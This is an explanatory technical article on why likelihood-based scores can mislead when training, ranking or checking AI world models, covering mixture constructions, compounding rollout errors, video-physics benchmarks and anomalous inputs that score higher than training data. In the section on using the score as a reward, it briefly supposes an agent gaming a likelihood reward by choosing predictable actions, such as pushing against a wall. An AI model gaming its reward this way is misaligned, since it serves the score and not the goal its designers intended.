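# Why likelihood can mislead as a target for AI systems that build world models

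## World models, likelihood and the three uses of a fit score

A world model predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the past and the action an agent takes. An agent can use it to predict what actions will do before taking them, which helps when real trials are slow, expensive or unsafe. Engineers usually train, choose or accept a world model by its fit, meaning how well it reproduces a record of what an agent did and what happened next. The standard measure of fit is likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded data. Several scores with other names are also likelihoods.

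Researchers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while someone in reinforcement learning judges it by whether an agent performs better with it. The common core is a prediction of the next state from the current state and an action. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write it as a conditional probability distribution,

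$$s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. One recorded triple $(s, a, s')$ is a transition. Feeding the predicted state back into the model with a further action, and repeating this, gives a rollout: a predicted future of many steps. A planner is the procedure that searches these futures. It rolls out several candidate sequences of actions, scores where each one leads against the agent's goal, and picks the most promising.

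### A learned model and an authored one

A learned world model stores its predictions in the trained parameters of a neural network. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a well-known example trained on experience from games and simulated robots. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a compact code that the rest of the network uses. A recurrent network updates its memory from the previous memory, latent state and action. The model uses that memory to predict a distribution over the next latent state before the next image arrives. Other parts turn the latent state back into an image and predict the reward. Given five images of a maze or a four-legged robot and the full list of upcoming actions, the model produced the next 45 frames without access to any of them.

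An authored world model is a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model the rules of a game in ordinary prose and records of a few games of random moves, and had it write the rules as Python code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) lists the functions such a program needs. These include `legal_actions(state)`, which returns the permitted moves, `apply_action(state, action)`, which returns the next state, `is_terminal(state)`, which reports whether the game is over, and `returns(state)`, which gives the final scores. For tic-tac-toe, `apply_action` might copy the board, write the current player's mark into the chosen square and pass the turn. The language model only writes the code, and the world model is that code plus whatever executes it, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain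 in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*.

Lehrach and colleagues turned the recorded transitions into automatic tests, ran the program against them, and sent the error messages back to the language model until every test passed or the budget ran out. The resulting score is transition accuracy, the share of recorded transitions that the program reproduces exactly. (Strictly, Lehrach and colleagues count individual tests and Aguilar Martín counts whole transitions.)

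### Log-likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

If a model gives probability $q(x)$ to an observation $x$, its log-likelihood on $x$ is $\log q(x)$. Its score on a record of $N$ observations is the average of their log-likelihoods. The logarithm turns products of many small probabilities into sums, and with base 2 the unit is the bit.

Take a door in a game that sticks, so that it opens on three pushes out of four. Write $p$ for this true distribution. Its entropy,

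$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

measures how unpredictable the door is on average: 0.811 bits here, against 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a door that always opens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to a model $q$ is the average log-likelihood lost by using $q$ in place of the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio and rearranging gives the identity on which everything else rests:

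$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)] = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The door's entropy doesn't depend on the model, so raising the average log-likelihood lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A model that gives the door a 50% chance of opening scores −1 bit per push on average, and one that gives it 90% scores −0.944. The true distribution scores −0.811, which leaves divergences of 0.189 and 0.133 bits, so the overconfident model is the better of the two. In practice $p$ is unknown, but Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) point out in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that samples are enough. Averaging $\log q$ over the recorded data estimates the expected log-likelihood, and the unknown entropy is a constant, so it doesn't affect the optimization.

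A world model's prediction depends on a state and an action, so training reduces a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each state-action pair. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the training data, so a pair that makes up a millionth of the data gets a millionth of the weight.

### How a model computes a likelihood

A model can list a probability for each of a door's two outcomes, but no model can do this for every possible colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each. Two constructions avoid the need for such a list while keeping the likelihood exact.

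An autoregressive model predicts each element of the data from the elements before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the likelihood of the whole:

$$q(x) = \prod_{i} q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this to images. Their network reads a picture row by row and pixel by pixel, and within each pixel it predicts red, then green given red, then blue given both. At every step it outputs 256 probabilities that sum to one. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of 3,072 terms, each the log-probability of the value that actually occurred. Language models work the same way on tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. A language model that engineers fine-tune to predict the next webpage or terminal output therefore trains on token-level likelihood, as Li and colleagues note.

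A normalizing flow takes another route. It maps data invertibly to simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes the density of the data by a change of variables. If $f$ is the map from data to noise and $p_0$ the density of the noise, then

$$\log q(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or shrinks a small volume around $x$. It is needed because probability is conserved. If the inverse map spreads a patch of noise over twice the volume, the patch's total probability stays the same, so its density halves.

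With Gaussian noise, the training loss becomes half the squared length of $f(x)$ minus the log-determinant, up to a constant. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* that minimising the squared length pulls data towards zero and, on its own, would let the map collapse everything onto one point. Subtracting the log-determinant penalises that collapse. Their model, TarFlow, combines the two constructions. It splits an image into patches, then shifts and scales each patch by amounts that depend only on earlier patches. This makes the matrix of derivatives triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries and is quick to compute.

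### Bits per dimension, and why pixels need noise

Larger images have more values and so larger total scores. Bits per dimension corrects for this by dividing the negative log-likelihood in base 2 by the number of values in the input, $-\log_2 q(x)/D$. Lower means a better fit. Van den Oord and colleagues count each colour value separately, so $D$ is 3,072 for a colour image with 1,024 pixels. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, instead describes the divisor as the number of pixels.

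On CIFAR-10, a standard set of such images, a model that gives all 256 levels equal probability scores 8.00. A multivariate Gaussian scores 4.70, and the best network in the 2016 paper scored 3.00. The score is the number of bits per value that a compression scheme built on the model would need, apart from a small overhead. At 3.00, an average test image takes 9,216 bits, compared with 24,576 for the raw file. Even a gap of 0.1 between two models comes to 307 bits per image, so the better model typically gives an image about $2^{307}$ times the probability. On 64 by 64 images from the larger ImageNet collection, the 2016 networks reached 3.63, and TarFlow was the first model to get below 3.

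Models that output a density, such as flows, can score arbitrarily well on stored images by learning only that pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose a model's density for one pixel places a thin spike on each of these numbers, with $1/256$ of the probability in each spike. If the spikes are $2^{-20}$ wide, the density on every real pixel is $2^{12}$, and the score is −12 bits per dimension. Thinner spikes improve the score without limit.

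The remedy is to add noise. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, set out why it works. Add to each pixel value $x$ a random number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and score the density on $x + u$. Let $Q(x)$ be the total probability that the density places on the unit cell starting at $x$. Because the logarithm is concave, an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average, so

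$$\int_{[0,1]^D} \log q(x+u)\, du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\, du \;=\; \log Q(x).$$

The noisy score is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a discrete model, $Q$, on the original pixels. The spikes no longer raise the score, since almost all the noisy values fall between them, where the density is zero. The uniform density scores exactly 8 bits per dimension, as it should, and scores from flows can be compared with those from discrete autoregressive models. The width of the noise has to match the spacing of the pixel values, and the best choice of noise also depends on its purpose. Zhai and colleagues measure likelihood with this kind of uniform noise, but found that training with Gaussian noise more than ten times as strong gave better-looking samples.

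### Squared error and transition accuracy as likelihoods

Many world models never report a likelihood. They report squared error, the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation. Suppose, though, that the prediction $\hat{x}$ is the centre of a Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then

$$-\ln q(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{D}{2} \ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

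and the second term does not depend on the prediction. Minimizing squared error and maximizing this Gaussian likelihood are the same thing. The assumption comes along with it: a Gaussian has one peak, so where a door may end up open or shut, the best prediction under squared error is a blend of the two.

The Dreamer models move freely between the two descriptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the loss for this family as the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the observations, the negative log-likelihood of the rewards, and a KL divergence between the latent state inferred with the new image and the one predicted without it. This sum is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of what the agent saw. DreamerV3 changes the weights and ignores a KL term once it falls below a floor, so its loss is no longer exactly that bound. It also trains the reconstruction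 by squared error on rescaled values. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026) still trains a DreamerV3-type model with the log-likelihood term. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built for Minecraft video in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), is further from a likelihood of the observations. Its network receives latent frames mixed with noise and learns, largely by squared error, to recover the clean ones. That corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood for the clean frame given the noisy one, which is not the likelihood of the video itself.

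Transition accuracy looks less like a probability, since a program that computes a game's next state simply gets it right or wrong. But give the program a small error rate $e$. Say that the state it returns has probability $1-e$, and that the remaining $e$ is spread evenly over $M$ alternative states. On $N$ recorded transitions of which the program gets $k$ wrong, the log-likelihood is

$$(N-k)\log(1-e) + k \log\frac{e}{M} \;=\; N\log(1-e) - k \log\frac{(1-e)M}{e}.$$

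For any $e$ below one half, the factor that multiplies $k$ is positive. If every program has the same $e$ and $M$, fewer mistakes always mean a higher likelihood, so likelihood ranks programs in the same order as transition accuracy, $1 - k/N$. With $e = 0.01$ and $M = 99$, each mistake lowers the log-likelihood by about 13.3 bits. This penalty grows without bound as $e$ approaches zero, so the usual requirement of a perfect score on the record amounts to rejecting every program under which the record would have been impossible. Programs that make no mistakes on the record all have the same likelihood.

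### Why likelihood is the default

Theis and colleagues called log-likelihood the de facto standard for training and evaluating generative models, and there are good reasons to use it. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Plausible alternatives, such as using the probability itself without the logarithm, fail this test. For the sticking door, an honest forecast of 75% would score 0.625 on average under that rule, while a false claim of certainty would score 0.75. With the logarithm, a claim of certainty scores minus infinity the first time the door stays shut.

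The score has a meaning outside statistics because a model that predicts better can store the same data in fewer bits. On fresh data, a model cannot achieve this compression by memorizing its training set. The score also requires only recorded data, not a human judge or access to the true distribution.

Most importantly, the true distribution maximizes likelihood, which is a strong property for a world model. If $q(s' \mid s, a)$ equals the true distribution for every state and action, then the model assigns every rollout its true probability, and a planner that searches the model faces the same decision problem as one that searches the world. Maximum likelihood recovers the true distribution if the data is unlimited and covers every state and action, and the model family contains the true distribution.

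Real models meet neither condition. Theis and colleagues observe that most training objectives lead to the same result when the model can match the data and the data are plentiful, but can lead to very different results when it cannot. For instance, a model can then have a high likelihood but generate poor samples, or the reverse.

### Three uses of one score

A fit score depends on a model and some data, and people use it in three ways that differ in which of the two may vary.

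The oldest use of a fit score is to train models, or to rank them, on the same data. The entropy term is then the same for every candidate, so a difference in average log-likelihood is exactly a difference in KL divergence, and all the arguments for likelihood apply directly. The score does not provide an absolute standard. Nobody knows the entropy of natural images, for example, so 3.00 bits per dimension is good or bad only in comparison with other models' scores. But a deterministic game has no entropy in its transitions, which is why an acceptance test for an authored model can sensibly require 100% accuracy.

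Judging whether an input is familiar means comparing scores for different inputs under a fixed model. *Imagine-RL* (2026), a method for robot control, does something similar when it derives its confidence in its world model's predictions from the prediction residual, the gap between what the model predicted and what followed. The identity with KL divergence does not justify this use, because it applies to averages over the data, not to single cases. Under a perfect model of the sticking door, an opening scores −0.415 bits and a failure scores −2, though both are ordinary. The problem is worse with images, because anomalous inputs can score higher than the training data.

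The score can also serve as a reward. In *ThinkWorld* (2026), a vision-language model writes out its reasoning about how a scene will change and uses it to predict the future scene. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the similarity between the predicted and observed futures as the reward. Li and colleagues describe text world models that are rewarded for exactly matching the recorded next state. In both cases the record is fixed, so the model can raise its reward only by changing its predictions. An agent in a live environment can also raise its reward by choosing actions with predictable results, because its actions determine which data it is scored on. If log-likelihood were its only reward, it would do better to push against a wall than to try the sticking door.

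## Judging a model's generated futures by its likelihood

A planner works with futures that its world model generates, so engineers would like the model with the best likelihood to also generate the best futures. This holds for a perfect model, but Theis and colleagues used two simple constructions to show that likelihood and the quality of generated samples are largely independent for imperfect models of high-dimensional data such as images and video.

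### Excellent likelihood, terrible samples

Take a good image model with density $p$ and a bad one, $q$, that generates white noise. Now build a third model that uses the good one 1% of the time and the bad one 99% of the time. Its density is $0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$. Since $q(x)$ is never negative, dropping its term can only lower the sum, so

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log\left[0.01\,p(x)\right] \;=\; \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

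On any image, the mixture loses at most $\log 100$ in log-likelihood, which is 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or 6.64 bits. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models on 32 by 32 colour images can differ by thousands of nats. For an image of that size, the mixture's loss is about 0.002 bits per dimension, so someone comparing scores to two decimal places would probably not notice that 99 in 100 of its samples are noise.

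The loss depends only on the mixing weight, while the log-likelihood grows with the number of values, so the problem is worse for larger images. At 256 by 256 pixels, the loss is about 0.00003 bits per dimension. The bound also holds for any bad component. If the component generated sharp frames in which a ball passes through a wall, the mixture would still lose at most 4.61 nats.

It is just as easy to construct a model with realistic samples and poor likelihood. One such model stores the training images and places a very narrow Gaussian around each one. Its samples are near-copies of real pictures, with noise too faint to see, but its likelihood on new images is very low. Suppose the Gaussians have a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a new image differs from the nearest stored one by about 20 levels at each value. The penalty is $20^2/2 = 200$ nats per value, or roughly 290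 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for a uniform guess. The equivalent world model would replay recorded episodes, which always look realistic but are of little use in a new situation.

Theis and colleagues then combine the two constructions by replacing the noise in the mixture with the near-copies. The samples now look real 99% of the time, and the likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Good samples are therefore a poor guide to likelihood. An earlier study had found that models with better likelihoods also fooled human observers more often, but it used small image patches, and all its models were trained to maximize likelihood. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear for models with other training objectives.

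### What real data does to the mixture

None of this led Theis and colleagues to reject likelihood. In many applications a model starts from some real data $x$, such as the top half of a picture, and has to predict the rest. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's prediction then gives the good component a weight of

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the good model needs 3 bits per dimension on the top half and the noise model needs 8. The half-picture has 1,536 values, so the noise model is 7,680 bits behind. Its head start of 99 to 1 is worth only 6.6 bits. The weight $\alpha$ is then 1 for all practical purposes, and the mixture completes the picture as well as the good model would, even though it generates noise 99% of the time when it starts from nothing.

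This reply is important for world models because an agent normally starts from a real history. Whether the reply works depends on how the bad component enters the model.

Suppose a video model makes a good prediction for each frame with probability one half and emits noise otherwise. By the same inequality, it loses at most 1 bit per frame relative to the good predictor, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension for a frame of 3,072 values. But only about 1 in 1,024 of its ten-frame rollouts is free of noise. Giving the model a real history doesn't help, because it chooses between prediction and noise independently for each frame.

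A second model chooses only once, at the start of the trajectory, and picks the good component with probability 1/1,024. Like the first model, it loses at most 10 bits over ten frames, and one in 1,024 of its rollouts from scratch is clean. The two models differ once they receive a real first frame. The first then generates nine clean frames only once in 512 attempts. Nearly all of the second model's rollouts are clean, because the real frame is some 15,000 bits more probable under the good component than under noise, which far outweighs the 10 bits by which noise was more probable at the start.

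So two models can have the same total likelihood and the same share of good unprompted samples, while one is useless to a planner and the other is excellent. Scoring each frame separately would reveal the difference in principle, because the per-frame mixture loses 1 bit on every frame, whereas the trajectory mixture loses 10 bits on the first and almost nothing afterwards. But encoding a frame takes over 9,000 bits at 3 bits per dimension, so a 1-bit gap is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. Looking at a handful of rollouts would show immediately which model is useful to a planner.

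### Why weak models generate impossible futures

If a world model is too weak to fit the data, likelihood training can have an effect similar to deliberately mixing noise into the model.

Maximizing likelihood minimizes a KL divergence that averages over real data only. It penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something that really happens, but penalizes probability given to things that never happen only because that probability is missing elsewhere. A model that cannot match the true distribution therefore scores best by giving probability to everything that occurs, even if it must also give probability to many things that are impossible.

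Suppose a ball reaches a fork and is equally likely to end up near −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each position, but the model can only predict a single Gaussian. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Only 29% of its samples land within 0.3 of −1 or +1, and its most probable prediction is 0, where the ball never ends up. A narrow Gaussian around −1 would generate only realistic outcomes, but it would assign almost no probability to the half of the outcomes near +1. Its average log-likelihood would therefore be about −99 nats, compared with −1.4 for the broad Gaussian.

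Theis and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this comparison. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of several in three ways, minimizing either the KL divergence or one of two other measures of distance between distributions. The KL fit spread over the empty regions between the clusters. The other two fits concentrated on one cluster and missed part of the data. Which error is worse depends on the model's use. A planner that must avoid rare accidents needs a model that covers them, while a single cluster may be enough for someone who needs one plausible picture. Modern video models are far more flexible than a single Gaussian, so they should spread probability this way less, but they still cannot match the distribution of real video exactly.

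### Small errors that compound

Even a model with good one-step predictions can produce bad rollouts. In training and validation, a sequence model usually predicts each frame from the true frames before it, a practice called teacher forcing. During a rollout, it has to predict from its own earlier output. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) describes how a model trained only on perfect histories carries its inevitable errors forward and adds to them until long rollouts fail.

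How quickly errors build up in a rollout depends on whether the model recovers from its mistakes. Suppose it gets 1% of frames wrong when given the true history. If each mistake spoils only its own frame, a 100-frame rollout contains one bad frame on average. If a mistake also spoils every later frame, the average is 37, even though one-step accuracy is still 99%. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) treats video generation as imitation learning and reaches a general version of this result, in which small per-step errors add up linearly in expectation and quadratically in the worst case.

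*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six pretrained video models to predict how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling it hangs from. Each model generated 12 seconds of video in 2-second windows, starting each new window from the last 2 seconds of its own output. Starting from the true video instead removed 61–76% of the error in the lamp's horizontal position in the windows after the first. The lamp is a lightly damped pendulum, so 96–98% of an error carries over from one window to the next. The mean error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, whereas independent errors would have partly cancelled and grown with the square root of that number.

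Li and colleagues took the lamp's incorrect swing from a rollout, re-rendered it as clean frames, and gave those frames to the model as history. The error hardly changed, because the clean frames still showed the lamp with the wrong position and velocity.

*WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real robots performing the same actions, found a similar gap in seven models. Models that predicted well over short horizons were not consistently reliable over long ones. Some rollouts reproduced the robot arm's motion accurately but got the objects' behaviour wrong.

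One remedy is self-resampling, which makes long rollouts more stable by training the model on histories that contain simulated model errors. For evaluation, an alternative is to score the whole rollout against what really happened, but in a random environment a good rollout may differ from the one recorded future.

### Likelihood and sample quality in TarFlow

TarFlow, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, shows how poorly likelihood can reflect sample quality, even in a strong model. It scored 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 ImageNet images, better than the 3.20 of the best earlier model in their comparison. For this test, they trained and evaluated the model with the usual narrow uniform noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.002 when pixel values run from −1 to 1.

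Models trained with that noise could not generate sensible images, and sampling constantly ran into numerical problems. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the narrow noise makes the flow ill-conditioned, because the flow has to stretch a distribution with very little randomness into a full Gaussian. Unlike in the mixture example, the sampling procedure itself fails here, but the practical result is the same.

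Good samples took three changes:

- The stronger Gaussian training noise mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which exposes the model to the space between the training images.
- A denoising step after sampling, since a model trained on noisy images also generates noisy ones. It replaces a noisy sample $y$ with $y + \sigma^2 \nabla_y \log q(y)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $q$ is the model's density. If the density is right, this is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$.
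- Guidance, which pushes the model's predictions for a given class, such as "dog", away from its predictions without a class label. The samples become more typical and less varied.

Zhai and colleagues measured the effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. In one comparison on 64 by 64 images, guidance alone improved the FID from 25.3 to 5.7. In another, they varied the amount of training noise. The smallest amount seemed best before denoising, because the samples contained less visible noise, but a moderate amount gave better images after denoising. Their best model scored 2.66, close to good diffusion models, the strongest of which scored 1.55.

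The likelihood of 2.99 and the FID of 2.66 thus belong to different models. The attractive images were also made with guidance, so they are not ordinary samples from the density that the flow computes. But Zhai and colleagues also found that loss and FID fell together as a TarFlow model trained, and that across versions with different numbers of layers, a lower loss went with a better FID. Likelihood was a good guide to FID when the noise, the sampling method and the general design stayed fixed.

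Two successors from 2026 address the gap more directly. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "noise dilemma" in which training with little noise gives images with rich texture but poor overall structure, while training with a lot of noise gives good structure but blurry detail. The paper's model, iTARFlow, trains on a range of noise levels. It first generates a very noisy image with the right structure, then removes the noise in several small steps. Five steps give good-looking images, and ten are enough for the best FID.

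iTARFlow still trains by likelihood, but on noisy images. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flow Maps*, point out what this gives up. The flow has an exact likelihood for a noisy image, but the final denoising step lies outside the change-of-variables formula, so no exact likelihood is available for the clean image that people actually see. Their replacement learns invertible maps between different noise levels, including one that leads directly from pure noise to a clean image. One version trains by regression on points along the path from noise to data, and another matches whole distributions. On CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 ImageNet, the new models generated better images than flows of the same size with standard likelihood training, while keeping exact likelihoods for their clean samples.

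### Validation loss and physical correctness in video models

FID measures whether images look right, but a planner needs the video to show the correct events. Most current video models, such as Dreamer 4, learn by diffusion or flow matching, in which the network learns to undo added noise. The validation loss is the squared error of the network's predictions on new videos. When suitably weighted, this loss gives a bound on the log-likelihood, so researchers often use it as a rough substitute for likelihood.

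The clearest test of this loss is in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who trained video models from scratch to show a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube going through nine given turns. Only three faces are visible, so a model has to keep track of stickers that move out of view and come back. Because the cube always starts solved, the turns determine every later frame, and a program can check the colours exactly. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers are right.

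After 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion parameters had a lower validation loss than one with 70 million, but it got only 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41.00% for the smaller model. Anyone choosing between them by loss at that point would have picked the much less accurate model. The larger model later overtook the smaller one and eventually reached 83.7%.

Models with similar losses could also differ widely in accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared two models of about 95 million parameters that differed only in width and depth. Their losses were 0.001883 and 0.001864, a gap of 1%, but they got 24% and 37% of frames right, respectively. Loss was more useful within a single training run, where a lower loss generally came with higher accuracy.

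Part of the explanation is that much of a cube video can be right while the colours are wrong. One model drew a convincing cube early in training but needed about 17 times as much computation before it first got all the visible stickers right in an example after four turns. In a separate test, a model made the correct ninth turn in 80.6% of videos but showed the correct stickers afterwards in only 0.3%, because the stickers were already wrong before that turn.

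Compounding errors explain another part. The validation loss uses the true history, while the accuracy figures come from free-running videos. At 5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model got 10% of frames right after the ninth turn when it ran freely, and 45% when Guo and colleagues gave it the true video up to that turn. But 45% is still low, so the loss also failed to reflect errors that the model makes even with a correct history. The cube's rules were not too hard to learn, since a model with only 2.8 million parameters, working directly on sticker colours, got 94% of final states right after 20 turns. Training a small video model to also predict sticker colours raised its frame accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%.

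The lamp experiment is more favourable to prediction loss. Li and colleagues used no loss term that stated a physical law, and tested whether the models learned the laws anyway. The hardest law was that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, with a period 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. The nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training windows. Five of the six models still reproduced the effect when given 2 seconds of real motion to start from. Large pretrained models, at least, can therefore learn a feature that hardly affects the loss.

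A model's error was nevertheless a poor guide to which laws it had learned. Two models without a pretrained video generator had about half the position error of Wan, the best of the six, on 120 validation cases. But when they started from a single image of a lamp at 45° or 60°, they could not preserve its shape. In scenes with three lamps, they merged everything into one central object, the layout of every training video. Conversely, removing a small component from a version of Wan increased its error 4.5 times, yet the lamp still obeyed all three laws tested. These figures measure error in tracked position, not likelihood, so they support the cube result only indirectly.

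*The Flip Test* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond specially trained models. It gives a video model two nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. On simulated scenes, all 11 models tested, including recent ones built for robotics, did worse than chance. The benchmark doesn't compare the models' losses, so we can't use it to determine whether the model with the lowest loss did best.

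### Comparing real and impossible videos

A model that generates impossible events may still assign them a higher loss than real ones. The noise mixture, for example, uses about 8 bits per dimension to encode one of its noise samples and about 3 to encode a real image. Someone could therefore generate many samples and keep the one with the highest likelihood. With 16 samples, there is a 15% chance that at least one comes from the good component.

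*Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to real video generators. The method adds noise to a finished video, measures how well the same model predicts how to remove it, and treats a small error as a sign of plausible physics. In a small test that paired real videos with physically wrong ones the model had generated, the real video scored better in 82.2% of pairs. The researchers then generated 16 candidates for each prompt and kept the one with the best score. For the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, this raised the share of videos with acceptable physics on a standard set of prompts from 58.1% to 69.8%.

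Other evidence also suggests that video models represent more physics than their output shows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that a linear classifier using a video model's internal states could separate plausible from implausible videos with about 81% accuracy.

An earlier and stricter test was less encouraging. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) rendered pairs of simulated videos that looked alike except that one broke a physical law, for instance because a ball bounced back with too much energy. They added the same noise to both and checked which had the lower loss. Even the best of 12 models gave the impossible video the lower loss in 43.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Error rates varied widely by scene, with one version of Wan 2.1 wrong on 13.3% of pendulum pairs but 61.7% of pairs with a sliding block. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible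 events may be visually easier to predict than real ones.

The two results probably differ partly because of appearance. Yuan and colleagues matched the look of each pair, whereas a real video and a generated one differ in many ways besides physics, so the 82.2% may partly reflect those other differences. The models in the stricter test are also older. Still, those that made fewer mistakes on the pairs also tended to generate videos that people rated as more physically correct, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.44. Comparing likelihoods within matched pairs removes much of the effect of texture, lighting and background, which dominate an ordinary likelihood score.

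Hassan and colleagues faced the same problem when they selected videos. They gave more weight to the parts that move, because large static areas contribute heavily to the total error but contain little information about physics. Selecting HunyuanVideo's outputs by the unadjusted score reduced the share that both followed the prompt and had acceptable physics from 50.0% to 46.1%. Combining the adjusted and unadjusted scores gave 50.6%, barely above random choice. A likelihood score can favour a video because it is simple. Among still images, blurry or cartoon-like pictures can even have the highest densities.

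## Anomalous inputs that score higher than the training data

A world model's predictions are least reliable in situations unlike those in its training data, so an agent needs a way to recognize them. It can compute the likelihood of the current observation and distrust the model when that likelihood is very low, but this check can fail completely, because a model can assign higher likelihoods to whole datasets it has never seen than to its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in tests on images, reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trace the check to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop and list model-based reinforcement learning among the areas that need accurate densities.

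### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. Their network was small enough for a single graphics processor, but it still produced good samples and scored close to the original Glow (3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35). They then tested it on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits in the same 32 by 32 pixel format.

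The model scored 3.386 bits per dimension on its training photographs, 3.464 on new photographs from the same set, and 2.389 on the house numbers. Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so the log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for the average house number than for the average new photograph. A second Glow, trained on greyscale pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), scored 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on handwritten digits (MNIST).

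Histograms showed the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images did not cause these averages. A Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 photographs a modestly higher one. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) describe the same reversal between photographs and house numbers in *WAIC, but Why?*, and Choi and Jang had found it independently in an earlier version of the paper.

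The model scores worse on unfamiliar images than it would if it had been trained on them. On images of house numbers, a Glow trained on such images scores 2.057, which is 0.33 better than the Glow trained on photographs. But house numbers are so much easier to predict than photographs that the raw score doesn't reveal this difference.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of such a check. When likelihood is the score, the AUROC equals the probability that a random familiar input has a higher likelihood than a random anomalous one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow with photographs as the familiar inputs and house numbers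 as the anomalous ones. The house number therefore has the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

### Controls that did not remove the effect

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and in variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a latent code and train on a lower bound on the likelihood. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) later gave numerical results for PixelCNN and added two sets of anomalous images, faces and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST).

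| Model | Trained on | Bits per dimension, new images from the same set | Bits per dimension, anomalous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 2.13 (SVHN) |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.33 (CelebA) |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 1.50 (MNIST) |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.48 (KMNIST) |

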